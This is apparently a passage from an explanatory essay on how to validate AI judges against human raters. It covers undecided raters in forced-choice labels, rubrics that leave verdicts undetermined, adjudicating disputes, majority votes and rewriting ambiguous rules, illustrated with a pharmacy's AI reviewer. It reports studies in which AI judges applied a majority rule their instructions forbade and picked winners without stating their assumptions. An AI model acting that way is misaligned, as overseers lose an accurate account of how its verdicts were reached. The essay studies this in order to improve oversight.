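The votes therefore depend on a habit that has nothing to do with what the raters think of the item:

| What undecided raters do | Tick yes | Tick no | Accept yes | Accept no |
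|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always tick no | 20% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Toss a coin | 35% | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| Always tick yes | 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% |

The last two columns add up to more than 100% because they count the undecided raters twice. Suppose the pharmacy wants to hold back any reply that at least 40% of its pharmacists would accept as medical advice. Half of them would accept this one, so the pharmacy should hold it back. If it applies the 40% threshold to the ticked boxes instead, it will send the reply unless enough of its undecided pharmacists happen to tick "yes".

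The same habit can make a good AI judge look bad. Suppose undecided pharmacists always tick "no", so 20% of the pharmacists tick "yes". The pharmacy runs two AI judges on the item many times. Judge A has the same response sets as the pharmacists but ticks "yes" when undecided, so it ticks "yes" half the time. Judge B is never undecided, and accepts only "yes" on 20% of its runs and only "no" on the rest. Anyone comparing votes would choose Judge B because its votes match the pharmacists' perfectly, even though it accepts "yes" much less often than they do.

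Guerdan and colleagues prove that a reversal like this, where two measures of agreement rank a pair of judges in opposite orders, will occur on some set of ratings unless one measure always improves when the other does.

### Why more raters do not help

Developers often respond to unreliable labels by hiring more raters. This works when the problem is random error, but it can't recover response sets from forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice data reveal the response sets if and only if the task is fully specified, meaning the form has exactly one option for each response set a rater might have. A yes-or-no form has two options, but raters can have three response sets (only yes, only no, or both).

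The proof rests on the columns of the matrix. The column for undecided raters, (f, 1 − f), is a mixture of the other two, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A group of undecided raters therefore produces the same votes as some group of decided ones. If undecided raters toss a coin, a 35% vote for "yes" fits all of these groups:

| Accept only yes | Accept only no | Accept both | Tick yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 65% | 0% | 35% |
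| 20% | 50% | 30% | 35% |
| 5% | 35% | 60% | 35% |

In the top row everybody is certain, and in the bottom row most people would have accepted either answer. With 10,000 raters instead of 100, the pharmacy could measure the 35% vote more precisely, but it still couldn't tell which row described its raters.

The form could add a third option, "both answers are reasonable", for raters to tick exactly when they think so. Each of the three response sets would then have its own option, so the pharmacy could read a rater's response set directly from the ticked box. Telling raters to tick "yes" whenever they are undecided is a partial fix. The share ticking "yes" would equal the share who accept "yes", but the pharmacy couldn't tell which of those raters were undecided.

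The theorem assumes that raters make no slips. The full model has another matrix for slips, to account for raters who overlook an answer they would accept on a careful reading. Slips would only make the response sets harder to recover.

### Eight AI judges on eleven tasks

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice on 11 rating tasks from existing datasets, including rating the toxicity of online comments and the fluency of summaries. Eight commercial language models served as judges, and each rated every item ten times by forced choice and ten times by listing all the reasonable options. The researchers then chose the best judge by various measures of agreement and checked how well it decided which outputs to block and estimated how many outputs had a given property.

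On the toxicity task, the judge ranked first by forced-choice agreement performed 30% worse than the actual best judge, which the same ranking had placed second from the bottom. The NeurIPS version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers nine models and reports gaps of up to 31%.

"Really best" depends on an assumption, because the datasets contained only forced choices and nobody collected the human raters' response sets. The researchers assumed a probability that a person who ticked "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", and repeated the analysis for a range of values. (In the example above, if undecided raters always tick "no", this probability is 0.3 / 0.8, or about 0.38.) The experiments show how badly a ranking can go wrong if people resolve their doubts in certain ways, but not how often people do so.

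The evidence about the AI judges is firmer, since they answered in both formats. When some judges chose the negative answer in rating the fluency of summaries, they would also have accepted the positive one about 10% of the time; for others, the figure was 53%. These differences could lead to choosing the wrong judge even when the researchers assumed that the human raters were never undecided. On the fluency task, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo came out best in one comparison of forced choices, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. On one of the language inference tasks, however, using kappa led to the right choice. These models are now old, but the arithmetic behind the reversals applies to newer ones too.

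### What to ask raters instead

Guerdan and colleagues recommend fully specifying the task wherever possible, by adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie". Where that isn't possible, they recommend having raters tick every answer they consider reasonable, then comparing how often people and the AI judge accept each answer. One way to compare them is to square the difference for each answer and add up the squares. In the example above, Judge A scores 0 and Judge B scores (0.5 − 0.2)² + (0.8 − 0.8)² = 0.09, so this measure correctly ranks Judge A higher.

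A developer who has a large set of forced choices can collect both kinds of rating on a small sample and use it to estimate how people choose when more than one answer seems acceptable. In the experiments, one or two hundred pairs of ratings worked almost as well as knowing exactly how people choose. But the researchers had built the human response sets from a single fixed habit per task, which made that habit easy to estimate.

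When only forced-choice ratings are available, Guerdan and colleagues suggest comparing the full spread of votes instead of only the most common answer. They favour Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and gives different results depending on which comes first. Their main text recommends putting the human votes first, but according to a caption in the appendix, the opposite order worked better, so a developer has reason to test both.

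Response sets take raters more effort, and the number of possible sets grows quickly with the number of options. A five-point scale has 31 possible sets, so the researchers reduced the summary ratings to two options. The method also assumes that all undecided raters behave alike. If senior pharmacists flag when in doubt and junior ones pass, a single estimate of f will be wrong for both groups.

An overseer can use response sets to apply the reasonableness standard to many labels at once. The pharmacy can ask people who know the rulebook which labels a careful reader could give to each reply. If most of them would accept the AI's label, it is probably not an error, even if they would have chosen another. But a pharmacist who has forgotten the page on dosage may accept two labels when the rulebook allows only one, so someone still has to check the rulebook.

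### Keeping track of who gave each label

Suppose ten pharmacists label twenty replies that repeat the dose printed on a medicine's packet, and five of the ten flag each reply. Perhaps the same five pharmacists flag all twenty because they think repeating the dose is medical advice. Or perhaps every pharmacist flags ten of the twenty more or less at random. The vote split and Krippendorff's alpha are the same in both cases, so the two can be told apart only if there is a record of which pharmacist gave each label.

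Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, found several patterns behind low agreement. In one of their datasets, three annotators labelled 1,677 short passages of Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* with up to three emotions each. Two of the annotators chose the same first emotion for 42% of the passages and had at least one emotion in common for 62%. When one chose anger, the other was 2.4 times as likely as usual to choose disgust. They were often choosing different labels from a pair of overlapping categories.

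The third annotator had labelled only 184 passages. On a scale from 0 to 1, that annotator's agreement with the other two was about 0.08 across the whole book but 0.38 to 0.39 on those 184 passages, so much of the apparent disagreement came from missing labels. The other two also agreed more with each other on those passages, which suggests that the third annotator had picked easier ones. The higher figure is therefore not a corrected estimate for the whole book.

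Öhman and colleagues also examined a set of emotion labels from 82 raters. Some raters gave more labels than others on the same texts, and the most generous gave almost two more per text. After the researchers allowed for this, individual raters still tended to merge some neighbouring emotions, such as anger and annoyance, and to separate others. At the pharmacy, two AI reviewers could raise the same total number of flags for different reasons. One that flags more of everything has a low threshold, while one that flags more packet doses and nothing else has probably drawn the boundary of "medical advice" in a different place.

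### Splitting the variation into parts

Chew and colleagues, who reanalysed the VariErr labels, offer a more formal way to separate such patterns. They borrow it from survey research and psychological testing, where researchers treat an answer as a true value plus several kinds of error. For labels, their framework separates four sources of variation:

| Source | Example at the pharmacy |
|---|---|
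| Item difficulty | Everyone struggles with a reply that mixes a packet dose and a vague remark about the customer's age |
| Annotator tendency | One pharmacist flags more replies of every kind |
| Passing noise | A tired pharmacist flags a reply that she would pass the next morning |
| Fit between annotators | Two pharmacists regularly accept each other's reasons and reject those of a third |

To measure these, annotators assess one another's labels as well as giving their own. A statistical model then estimates how much the chance of acceptance varies with each source:

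log-odds of acceptance = baseline + author + assessor + item + author–assessor pair

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that the assessor accepts the label and the chance that they reject it. If most of the variation comes from the items, annotators seem to be aiming at one shared truth that is harder to see in some items than in others, which would justify collecting a consensus label. If it comes mostly from the people and from particular pairs of people, annotators seem to be working from several stable readings, which would be a reason to keep the labels separate.

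Chew and colleagues applied the model to the VariErr annotators' verdicts on one another's explanations. A typical assessor accepted a typical explanation about 90% of the time. The table converts the model's estimates into percentages by making one source at a time less favourable by one standard deviation:

| Source | Variance | Chance of acceptance when this source is less favourable |
|---|---|---|
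| Assessor | 1.16 | 76% |
| Item | 0.94 | 78% |
| Author–assessor pair | 0.23 | 86% |
| Author | 0.02 | 89% |

The table gives only limited support to Chew and colleagues' conclusion that the annotators had several stable readings rather than one shared truth. By their own description, that pattern requires authors and pairs to account for much more of the variation than items do, but they accounted for much less. Assessors accounted for the most variation, but an assessor who rejects more explanations of every kind may simply be stricter. The pairs provide the most direct evidence of different readings, and their effect was real but modest.

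Other results depended on what the researchers counted as an error. Withdrawn labels varied by annotator and hardly at all by item, but departures from the consensus label varied much more by item than by annotator. The odds of such a departure were nine times as high on ambiguous items, but this result is somewhat circular because the researchers identified those items partly from the annotators' own labels.

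The framework assumes that the sources of variation in the labels add up and that the data can separate them. Separating them requires several people to label the same items, preferably more than once. Without repeated labels, a stable difference in how one person reads one item looks the same as passing noise. The model also left out the annotators' expertise, which could explain why some pairs agree. A single task can't show how labels vary in general, but the method would suit a pharmacy well, because the pharmacy can easily give its reviewer and pharmacists the same replies several times.

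### Agreement on a verdict the rubric does not support

All of these methods compare labels with other labels, but an AI and a person can agree on a verdict that their rubric doesn't support. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot user who asks how to get to campus. Reply A offers two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Reply B recommends one way and is very short. The rubric's four criteria reward naming two options, mentioning the cost, choosing one option, and using at most twelve words, so each reply meets two of them.

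If the two criteria that Reply A meets count for 35% each and the other two for 15% each, Reply A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, Reply B wins by the same margin. The rubric gives no weights, so it does not determine a winner. An AI judge that chooses Reply A may still match most people's choice, which would raise its agreement score.

Pan and colleagues test for this by trying every set of weights that the rubric allows. They give each criterion a value of +1 if it favours Reply A, −1 if it favours Reply B and 0 if it favours neither, then calculate the weighted total:

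gap = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The rubric supports Reply A only if the smallest possible gap is above zero, and Reply B only if the largest possible gap is below zero. In the campus example, the gap is +0.40 under one set of weights and −0.40 under the other, so the rubric supports neither reply. If the only constraint on the weights is that each must be positive, a rubric supports a reply only if that reply is better on at least one criterion and worse on none.

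The researchers then built a test of 4,200 pairs of replies to simple tasks such as addition and unit conversion. In 1,345 of the pairs, some criteria favoured one reply and some the other. They gave six openly available models the exact result on each criterion, told them to answer "underdetermined" when the criteria conflicted, and forbade them to invent weights or go by the majority of criteria. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, all six models were right on every pair without a conflict, but they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the pairs with one, depending on the model.

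The researchers swapped the order of the replies to test whether these were real preferences. The models chose the same reply both times in 577 cases, and it was always the one that won on more criteria. The models had applied the majority rule that the instructions prohibited. This is a concept error in the strict sense, although an overseer who also favours the majority would never notice it. Models with reasoning turned on made this mistake in only 2 of 9,720 judgments.

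But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. The researchers also gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol the replies themselves and a rubric that didn't specify how to weigh the criteria. It picked a winner in 176 of 400 presentations where the criteria conflicted. In 119 of the 400 (29.8%), it picked a winner without stating the assumption behind its choice. When the researchers told it to withhold a verdict in such cases, it picked no winners.

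The rubric didn't rule out any of those 119 verdicts, so they aren't errors in the same way, and each could be a defensible alternative. But the rubric left a question open, and anyone reading the verdict would think the rubric had settled it. If a new overseer later weighed the criteria differently, the records would make it look as if the AI had started making mistakes.

### Disagreeing about the criteria or about their weights

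A person and an AI can reach different verdicts because they weigh the criteria differently or because they disagree about which reply is better on a criterion. Pan and colleagues separated these two causes using MultiPref, the preference dataset in which four people compared each pair of replies. Each person judged which reply was more helpful, which was more truthful, which was less harmful and which was better overall.

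The researchers took 2,707 comparisons in which the person's own scores and the average scores of the other three people each put one reply ahead, though not always the same one. Being ahead meant being better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The person's overall choice differed from the winner by their own scores in 16 cases (0.6%), and from the winner by the other people's scores in 780 (28.8%). Much of the disagreement about the winner therefore came from how people had scored the criteria. The 0.6% figure may be low partly because people gave their favourite reply better scores on everything, and the comparison leaves out the cases where weights matter most. Even so, an overseer who disagrees with an AI's overall verdict should compare their scores on each criterion with the AI's before discussing weights.

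The AI judges had the same difficulty. For 23 pairs of replies, all four people agreed which reply each criterion favoured, and the criteria conflicted. GPT-6.1-sol was instructed to withhold a verdict in such cases but picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid attempts. Each time, its own scores showed no conflict and supported the winner it picked, so it had followed the rule but scored the replies differently from the people.

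A rubric can also give each criterion a range of weights instead of a fixed one. Suppose each of four criteria must count for between 20% and 40%. A reply that wins on three criteria and loses on one will win overall, because even the least favourable weights give 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.2. When Pan and colleagues applied this rule to 30,425 human comparisons of chatbots, it decided 80.5% of them, up from 78.0% with no weights. The added verdicts contradicted the person's own overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the rest. Stating a range of weights lets others check more verdicts, but it doesn't guarantee that people share those weights. The method also assumes that a reply can make up for losing on one criterion by winning on others, so it doesn't fit a rule such as "never send a dangerous dose, however clear the wording".

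### One set of labels under two rulebooks

Using all of these methods, the pharmacy might find that its AI reviewer and three of its ten pharmacists flag every packet dose each time they see it. They accept each other's reasons and otherwise pass the same replies as their colleagues. This is the clearest pattern the statistics can produce, and it rules out slips and general strictness as explanations.

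The four labelers' reading of "medical advice" is a defensible alternative if the rulebook leaves the term undefined, but a shared mistake if the rulebook limits it to recommendations fitted to a particular customer. Their labels are the same in both cases, so any statistic calculated from the labels alone will be the same too.

A larger group would not settle the matter, because seven pharmacists, or seven AI judges with similar training, can misread a definition as easily as three. Annotators who agree may be using the same shortcut, but they may also have learned from the same examples or lack the same expertise, as Chew and colleagues point out. The overseer can tell from the statistics that the packet-dose flags belong together and that reading a dozen of them will probably be enough, but still has to check that dozen against the rulebook.

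## Deciding the dispute and repairing the rule

Suppose the pharmacy checks its dozen packet-dose flags and finds that the rulebook permits both the reviewer's boundary and the overseer's. Someone then has to adjudicate, which means making a further judgment to settle the disputed label. The adjudicator decides which label this reply should get, and the pharmacy must also decide how to handle the next reply like it.

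### Setting up the adjudication

The overseer who corrected the flag is poorly placed to decide the dispute because they have already taken a side. A colleague who knows the rulebook can decide whether the AI misread it. But choosing between two boundaries that the rulebook permits amounts to making policy, so that decision belongs to whoever issued the rulebook or someone they have authorised.

The adjudicator should judge the reply before seeing either label, then read both sides' reasons with the names removed. Someone who knows which label came from the AI may dismiss it as a machine's mistake or defer to it too readily. Prose style can also reveal which reasons are the AI's, so a colleague might first shorten each side's reasons to one plain sentence.

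The adjudicator should also write down a reason for the verdict. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two people labelled 120 conversations between simulated customers and an AI agent working for an airline or a shop, without seeing any automatic evaluator's decisions. They disagreed on at least one of three questions in 62 of the conversations and settled those disagreements in a meeting. They kept a record of their original labels and wrote a justification for each final one, so anyone can check what changed and dispute the reason. However, the two people judged their own disagreements, and one of them was the paper's author, so seniority or persistence may have settled some of the disputes. Having a third person decide would have reduced that risk.

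The adjudicator also needs more than two possible verdicts. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared a cheap AI judge called JEV with OpenAI's GPT-6. A team member reviewed cases on which the two judges differed, without seeing their verdicts or the benchmark's labels, and could answer "indecisive". The reviewer did so in 7 of 29 disputes about ordinary chatbot replies and 11 of 69 about harder questions. Without that option, about one verdict in five would have been close to a guess.

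"Indecisive" could mean that both answers were acceptable or that the adjudicator was unsure of the facts. The pharmacy should offer these as separate verdicts, because the first requires a ruling and the second requires more evidence.

Some undisputed labels are also worth rechecking. On a set of fact-checking questions, the same reviewer examined 26 items on which both AI judges had contradicted the benchmark's label, and found that the evidence did not support the label on 24 of them. A review limited to items on which the judges disagreed with each other would have missed all 24.

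### Who turns out to be right

A few studies have re-examined disputes between people and AI systems. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, asked which tools, such as permission to read a database or send email outside the company, an AI agent needs for an office task. A language model chose the minimum set for each task. Noyan did the same for 60 tasks without seeing the model's choices, and their choices differed on 20. Noyan then reread each disputed case along with the model's justification, and attributed 10 of the differences to human error, 8 to model error and 2 to ambiguity.

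This is good evidence that a person's labels need checking before anyone uses them as an answer key, but weak evidence about whether people or models make more mistakes. With 18 decided disputes, the 95% range for the human share of the errors runs from about 34% to 75%. Noyan was also judging disputes over Noyan's own labels. Noyan might have favoured those labels out of pride or been swayed by the model's fluent justifications, and without a second reviewer we can't tell which had more influence.

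The tasks also carried a label rating the sensitivity of their data as low, medium or high. Noyan upheld the human label in 17 of 24 disputes and the model's in 6, and called one ambiguous. Noyan concludes that the model is less reliable on sensitivity than on permissions, but also describes the boundary between "medium" and its neighbours as ambiguous. If it is, we would expect far more than one dispute to be called ambiguous. A lone adjudicator applying a vague rule may simply treat their own boundary as the correct one.

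Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, used a stronger model, GPT-5.5, to adjudicate disagreements between AI graders and a human expert. Three inexpensive models graded 1,000 answers to Olympiad problems, and an answer passed only if all three passed it. Their combined pass-or-fail verdict differed from the expert's on 121 answers. GPT-5.5 regraded 40 of these without seeing any earlier grades. It agreed with the expert's verdict on 22 and with the three models' verdict on 18.

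The 40 answers included 25 of the 45 that only the models had passed, but just 15 of the 76 that only the human had passed. If we weight the results to match all 121 disputes, the human's share falls from 55% to about 52%. The sample therefore gives no reason to accept all of either side's labels.

Many of the disputes may also have come from the grading form. The human could award any score from 0 to 7, with 6 as the pass mark, but the instructions limited the models to 0, 1, 6 or 7. A model that found a proof mostly right but with a gap had to choose between 1 and 6. The human gave a 4 or 5 to 32 of the 45 answers that only the models passed. When GPT-5.5 agreed with the human that such an answer failed, it gave the answer a lower score than the human had, either 0 or 1.

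GPT-5.5's explanations often depended on one technical point, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. An examiner has to decide that question because it concerns the marking rules, and more mathematical ability won't answer it.

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) is the largest of these studies. Medical experts and fact checkers each reviewed 834 passages from chatbots' answers to health questions. In nearly all of them, the first annotators had disagreed with one another or with an AI judge, GPT-5. The medical experts confirmed about 90% of the 592 errors GPT-5 had reported, and found errors in 173 passages where it had reported none.

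This review showed that most of GPT-5's apparent false alarms were errors that people had missed. Without it, GPT-5 would have looked useless, because the first annotators' labels confirmed only 2% of the errors it reported on passages where those annotators were unanimous.

The adjudicators often disagreed too. Pairs of medical experts judging the same passage agreed 81% of the time, and pairs of fact checkers agreed 67% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was only about 0.05 for the medical experts and 0.15 for the fact checkers, partly because the adjudicators called most passages wrong, which makes agreement by chance likely. Cecil and Freedman therefore treat the verdicts as another perspective on each passage and caution against treating any single verdict as the truth.

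The procedure could also have influenced the verdicts. The medical experts judged each passage, read the comments from the earlier annotators and GPT-5, and then revised their judgments. Some reported an error only after reading the comments, which may have been right, or wrong but persuasive. The researchers recorded the first verdicts, so a later study could check the cases that changed. We can't infer from their results how reliable GPT-5 is on ordinary passages, because most of the passages in the pool were disputed.

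### Poor wording and reasonable pluralism

Adjudicators sometimes can't agree, however long they talk. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how this is handled at Forum AI, which builds AI judges from experts' reasoning. Senior experts write standards for a task, such as deciding whether a chatbot's answer about the news is politically neutral. Other experts apply the standards, and a senior expert settles each disputed label.

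The team also looks for patterns in the disputes. If experts keep disagreeing about one standard, the team revises it, because its definition may be ambiguous or its rating scale may divide the cases badly. Other disagreements remain because experts differ at a deeper level, which Goldfarb and colleagues call "reasonable pluralism". In these cases, a larger group of experts applies the same guidelines, and if they can't agree, the majority decides.

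The distinction is useful because better wording won't resolve a disagreement about what matters. But the paper doesn't explain how to tell the two apart. Its two experts' agreement (alpha) was 0.72 on neutrality and 0.65 on which way a biased answer leaned. The second figure is just below the team's target of 0.67, and either poor wording or deep disagreement could have produced it.

An overseer can check whether a standard's wording is causing experts to disagree by asking each expert to restate the standard in their own words and apply it to a few easy cases. If their restatements differ, the wording is probably at fault. If the restatements match but the experts still disagree about the hard case, the overseer can ask them to explain their disagreement without using the contested word. If they still disagree about aims, their disagreement is a good candidate for reasonable pluralism.

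### What a majority vote can settle

A majority vote always produces a decision if the panel has an odd number of members and nobody abstains, but the result is least stable when opinion is closely divided. Suppose 55% of all qualified pharmacists would call a packet dose harmless, and the pharmacy picks nine of them at random. The chance that at least five of the nine agree with the 55% is about 62%, so two panels chosen this way would reach opposite verdicts about 47% of the time. If 80% of pharmacists held the view, two panels would differ only about 4% of the time. Goldfarb and colleagues use the vote when a larger group has failed to agree, and some of those cases will be almost as closely divided as the 55% example. They acknowledge that a different, equally qualified panel might have produced different labels.

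Choosing how many votes to require also means choosing which mistakes to accept. Grayzel's study compared a majority rule, under which an answer needed two of three votes to pass, with a unanimous rule, which required all three. Of the answers that passed under the majority rule, 74% had also passed the human grader, compared with 86% under the unanimous rule. But the majority rule passed 91% of the answers the human had passed, while the unanimous rule passed 78%. A pharmacy that fears dangerous advice might therefore block a reply if even two pharmacists in nine object. It should set that threshold before anyone votes.

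A vote can also produce a verdict that contradicts the majority's own reasons. Suppose a reply counts as medical advice only if it recommends a treatment and is fitted to the customer. Three pharmacists vote:

| | Recommends a treatment? | Fitted to the customer? | Medical advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pharmacist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second pharmacist | Yes | No | No |
| Third pharmacist | No | Yes | No |
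| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

For each condition, most of them think the reply meets it, yet most vote that the reply isn't medical advice. If the pharmacy records both results, nobody can use the reasons to decide the next case. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. The pharmacy can avoid the contradiction by choosing in advance whether to vote on the conditions or on the verdict.

The fallback is therefore reasonable when the pharmacy must do something with the reply and further discussion isn't helping, but it provides little evidence that the minority made an error. The record should include the split and both sides' reasons, so that a 5–4 decision doesn't later look unanimous. Goldfarb and colleagues concede that their single labels lose possibly meaningful ambiguity, and they plan to record it in future.

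### Rewriting a rule until its readers agree

When the wording is at fault, the pharmacy can rewrite the rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to automate this. Under its definition, a rule is ambiguous to the extent that reasonable interpreters reach different verdicts on the same conversation.

The twelve simulated interpreters were a single language model given twelve different instructions for reading a rule. One was to read narrowly, like judges who keep to the text, and another was to read broadly, like judges who look to a law's purpose. The other ten came from more specific conventions that courts use to interpret statutes.

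He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the interpreters decide that a chatbot's reply complies with the rule, then

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 0 when all twelve agree and 1 when they split six to six. A single dissenter among the twelve gives about 0.41.

The researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models and kept the five that divided the interpreters most. A smaller model read each rule with three conversations that had split the interpreters, then wrote ten new versions of the rule. The researchers kept the version with the lowest average entropy and repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping early if a round lowered the entropy by less than 0.01. They also tried training the smaller model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reducing disagreement and staying close to the original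 wording.

Seven people then judged whether the revisions had changed the rules' meaning. For each rule, the table shows, in shortened form, the best of the revisions that most of the seven thought had not substantially changed the meaning. The entropies are averages over 5,000 real chatbot conversations that the researchers had not used for the rewriting.

| Original: the reply must... | Revision: the reply must... | Entropy before | Entropy after |
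|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
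| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These small edits produced large reductions, but three of them turn a duty to do something into a duty to avoid something. A muffin recipe doesn't oppose torture, so a literal reader might say it breaks the original rule, while a reader who considers the rule's purpose would pass it. Both would pass it under the revision. Few real conversations concern torture, so this change probably explains much of the improvement.

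The revised rule is also weaker, because a reply that describes torture without comment doesn't promote it but doesn't oppose it either. He et al. use this rule as an example of how a revision can change what a rule requires, although their discussion swaps the original and revised wording. The pharmacy should therefore have the rule's author approve a revision, even if most readers think its meaning is unchanged.

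Entropy also doesn't depend on which verdict the interpreters agree on. If all twelve decided that a muffin recipe fails to "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity", the entropy would be 0 and the rule would prohibit muffin recipes. The pharmacy could get near-perfect agreement by telling its reviewer to flag every reply that contains a number. He and colleagues accept that consistent verdicts may not be the ones the rule-maker wanted.

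One safeguard is for the rule's author to record the right labels for thirty replies, many of them near the boundary, before anyone rewrites the rule. A revision should both reduce disagreement and produce those labels. People and several different models should apply the revised rule, because all twelve of He's interpreters were the same model.

### Restricting how readers may interpret a rule

The second remedy leaves the rule's text alone and tells everyone how to read it, which suits a pharmacy that has to use its regulator's wording. He et al. tested this remedy on five openly available models from three companies. Without guidance, the models often disagreed. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those rules, this happened in more than 85%. One of the two required a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's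 benefit".

The researchers took the five rules that divided the models most and ran all 5,000 conversations under thirteen conditions. In each of twelve conditions, every model received the same reading instruction, and in the thirteenth, none received one. Giving no instruction produced the highest average entropy, or close to it, on all five rules. How much an instruction helped depended on the rule. Many of the twelve reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few reduced it for the rule about humanity's benefit.

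Restricting the permitted interpretations can increase entropy, although He et al. argue that it can't because the restricted set is smaller. Suppose eleven interpreters agree and one dissents, which gives an entropy of 0.41. If the restriction leaves only the dissenter and one of the eleven, the even split raises entropy to 1. A restriction is certain to help only if it leaves one reading that everyone applies the same way. The experiments fit this narrower claim, since some instructions did not consistently reduce disagreement.

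Without an instruction, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average, though most read a few rules narrowly. A reviewer that flags packet doses may therefore be showing a general tendency to read rules broadly rather than a view about medicine. Adding "Read prohibitions narrowly" would affect every prohibition in the rulebook, including one against revealing a customer's diagnosis, which the pharmacy may want read broadly. It is safer to attach the instruction to one rule and test it on that rule's cases.

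### Bringing differences into the open during the work

Both remedies begin after disputed labels have accumulated. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) proposes dealing with differences earlier, while a person and an AI are working together. Suppose someone asks an AI to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The AI adds bright colours and cartoons, but the person wanted fewer words and bolder shapes. Both readings fit the request. If the person replies "make it less childish", the AI may change the colours and leave all the text in place.

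Subramonyam and colleagues describe each side's interpretation as a "frame". It contains the features that side considers relevant, the values those features should take, how they depend on one another, any fixed limits and which features matter most. An alignment game is a series of exchanges in which the two sides find and repair a difference between their frames:

1. Something suggests a difference, such as a poster that looks wrong to the person.
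2. One side makes a move to diagnose or repair it.
3. The other side accepts, rejects or adapts the move.
4. One or both sides revise their frame.
5. They check the result and continue if the remaining difference still matters.

One side can supply missing information ("people will see this from across a hallway"), prompt a different way of thinking ("treat it like a museum display"), or change the frame directly ("readability matters more than novelty"). The two sides can stop once any remaining difference between their concepts no longer affects the task, or they can postpone the matter.

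In one of the paper's examples, an AI that writes quiz questions has trouble picking out what matters in a textbook passage. The AI could list the features it uses to judge importance, such as how often a name appears. The teacher would delete that feature and give more weight to causes and effects. Correcting the AI's idea of importance once should take less effort than rejecting one question after another.

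Subramonyam and colleagues haven't shown that this works. They reinterpret problems from earlier studies and suggest moves that might have helped, but they don't test those moves on users. They also note that the frame an AI displays may not match how the model works inside, so a teacher who deletes a feature should check whether the next questions change.

The method seems best suited to tasks where the user decides what counts as success. A pharmacist drafting a leaflet with an AI can settle what "clear" means for that leaflet. But if each pharmacist negotiated their own meaning of "medical advice" with the reviewer, customers would get different treatment depending on who was on shift. Pharmacists could still use such exchanges to discover that it is unsettled whether packet doses count as medical advice, then refer the question to someone who can decide it for everyone.

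### Settling the case, setting a precedent or amending the rule

The person with that authority can limit the decision to one reply, record it as a precedent for similar replies, or change the rulebook. Courts and legislatures divide this work in roughly the same way. As He and colleagues explain, American courts generally follow their earlier rulings, while legislatures and government agencies can rewrite or clarify a rule that keeps causing trouble.

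| Outcome | What it binds | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle the case only | One reply | The facts are unusual, or the adjudicator couldn't find a general reason | The same dispute returns and someone decides it differently |
| Record a precedent | Replies that match on the facts the ruling names | The kind of case recurs, but the pharmacy isn't ready to draw a general line | Readers stretch the precedent, or precedents pile up and conflict |
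| Amend the rule | Every later reply the rule covers | The wording misleads readers, or several precedents point the same way | The new wording changes labels that nobody meant to change |

For packet doses, a precedent is probably the best first step. It might read, "A reply that only repeats the dose printed on the customer's packet is not medical advice. This ruling doesn't cover children, or customers who have mentioned an illness or another medicine." It should also give the reason, such as that the manufacturer has already published the dose for general use, so that a later reader can work out whether the ruling should also apply to a dose from the manufacturer's website.

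A precedent can fill a gap in the rulebook, but it shouldn't contradict what the rulebook says. If the rulebook said that all dosage information is medical advice and the pharmacy came to regret it, the pharmacy should amend the rule. If it left the rule in place and set a contrary precedent, the reviewer would have to choose between them, and an overseer could call either choice an error.

Noyan's project gives an example of amending a rule. A language model wrote 600 plausible requests from employees at an invented company, without being given the list of tools each department was allowed to use. Another pass listed the tools each request needed. In 46 instances, a request needed a tool that the department's limits excluded. Noyan reviewed these and made three changes that widened the limits, such as giving data analysts access to the web. In two other changes, Noyan wrote down a restriction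 instead of widening the limits. For example, the legal department has to ask the data team for customer records rather than search the database itself.

After Noyan regenerated the requests under the revised policy, violations fell from 46 to 3. The drop shows that the requests and the policy now fit together, but widening the limits would have reduced the count even if doing so had been unwise. The more useful result is the list of five gaps, each of which Noyan settled by considering what the department's work required. A pharmacy could look for gaps the same way, by having a model that hasn't read the rulebook write a few hundred customer questions.

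### Labels that came before the ruling

Suppose the reviewer flagged a dozen packet doses in May, and on 1 June the pharmacy adopts the packet-dose precedent, under which such replies should pass. The May flags shouldn't count as errors, because the rulebook in force at the time allowed them.

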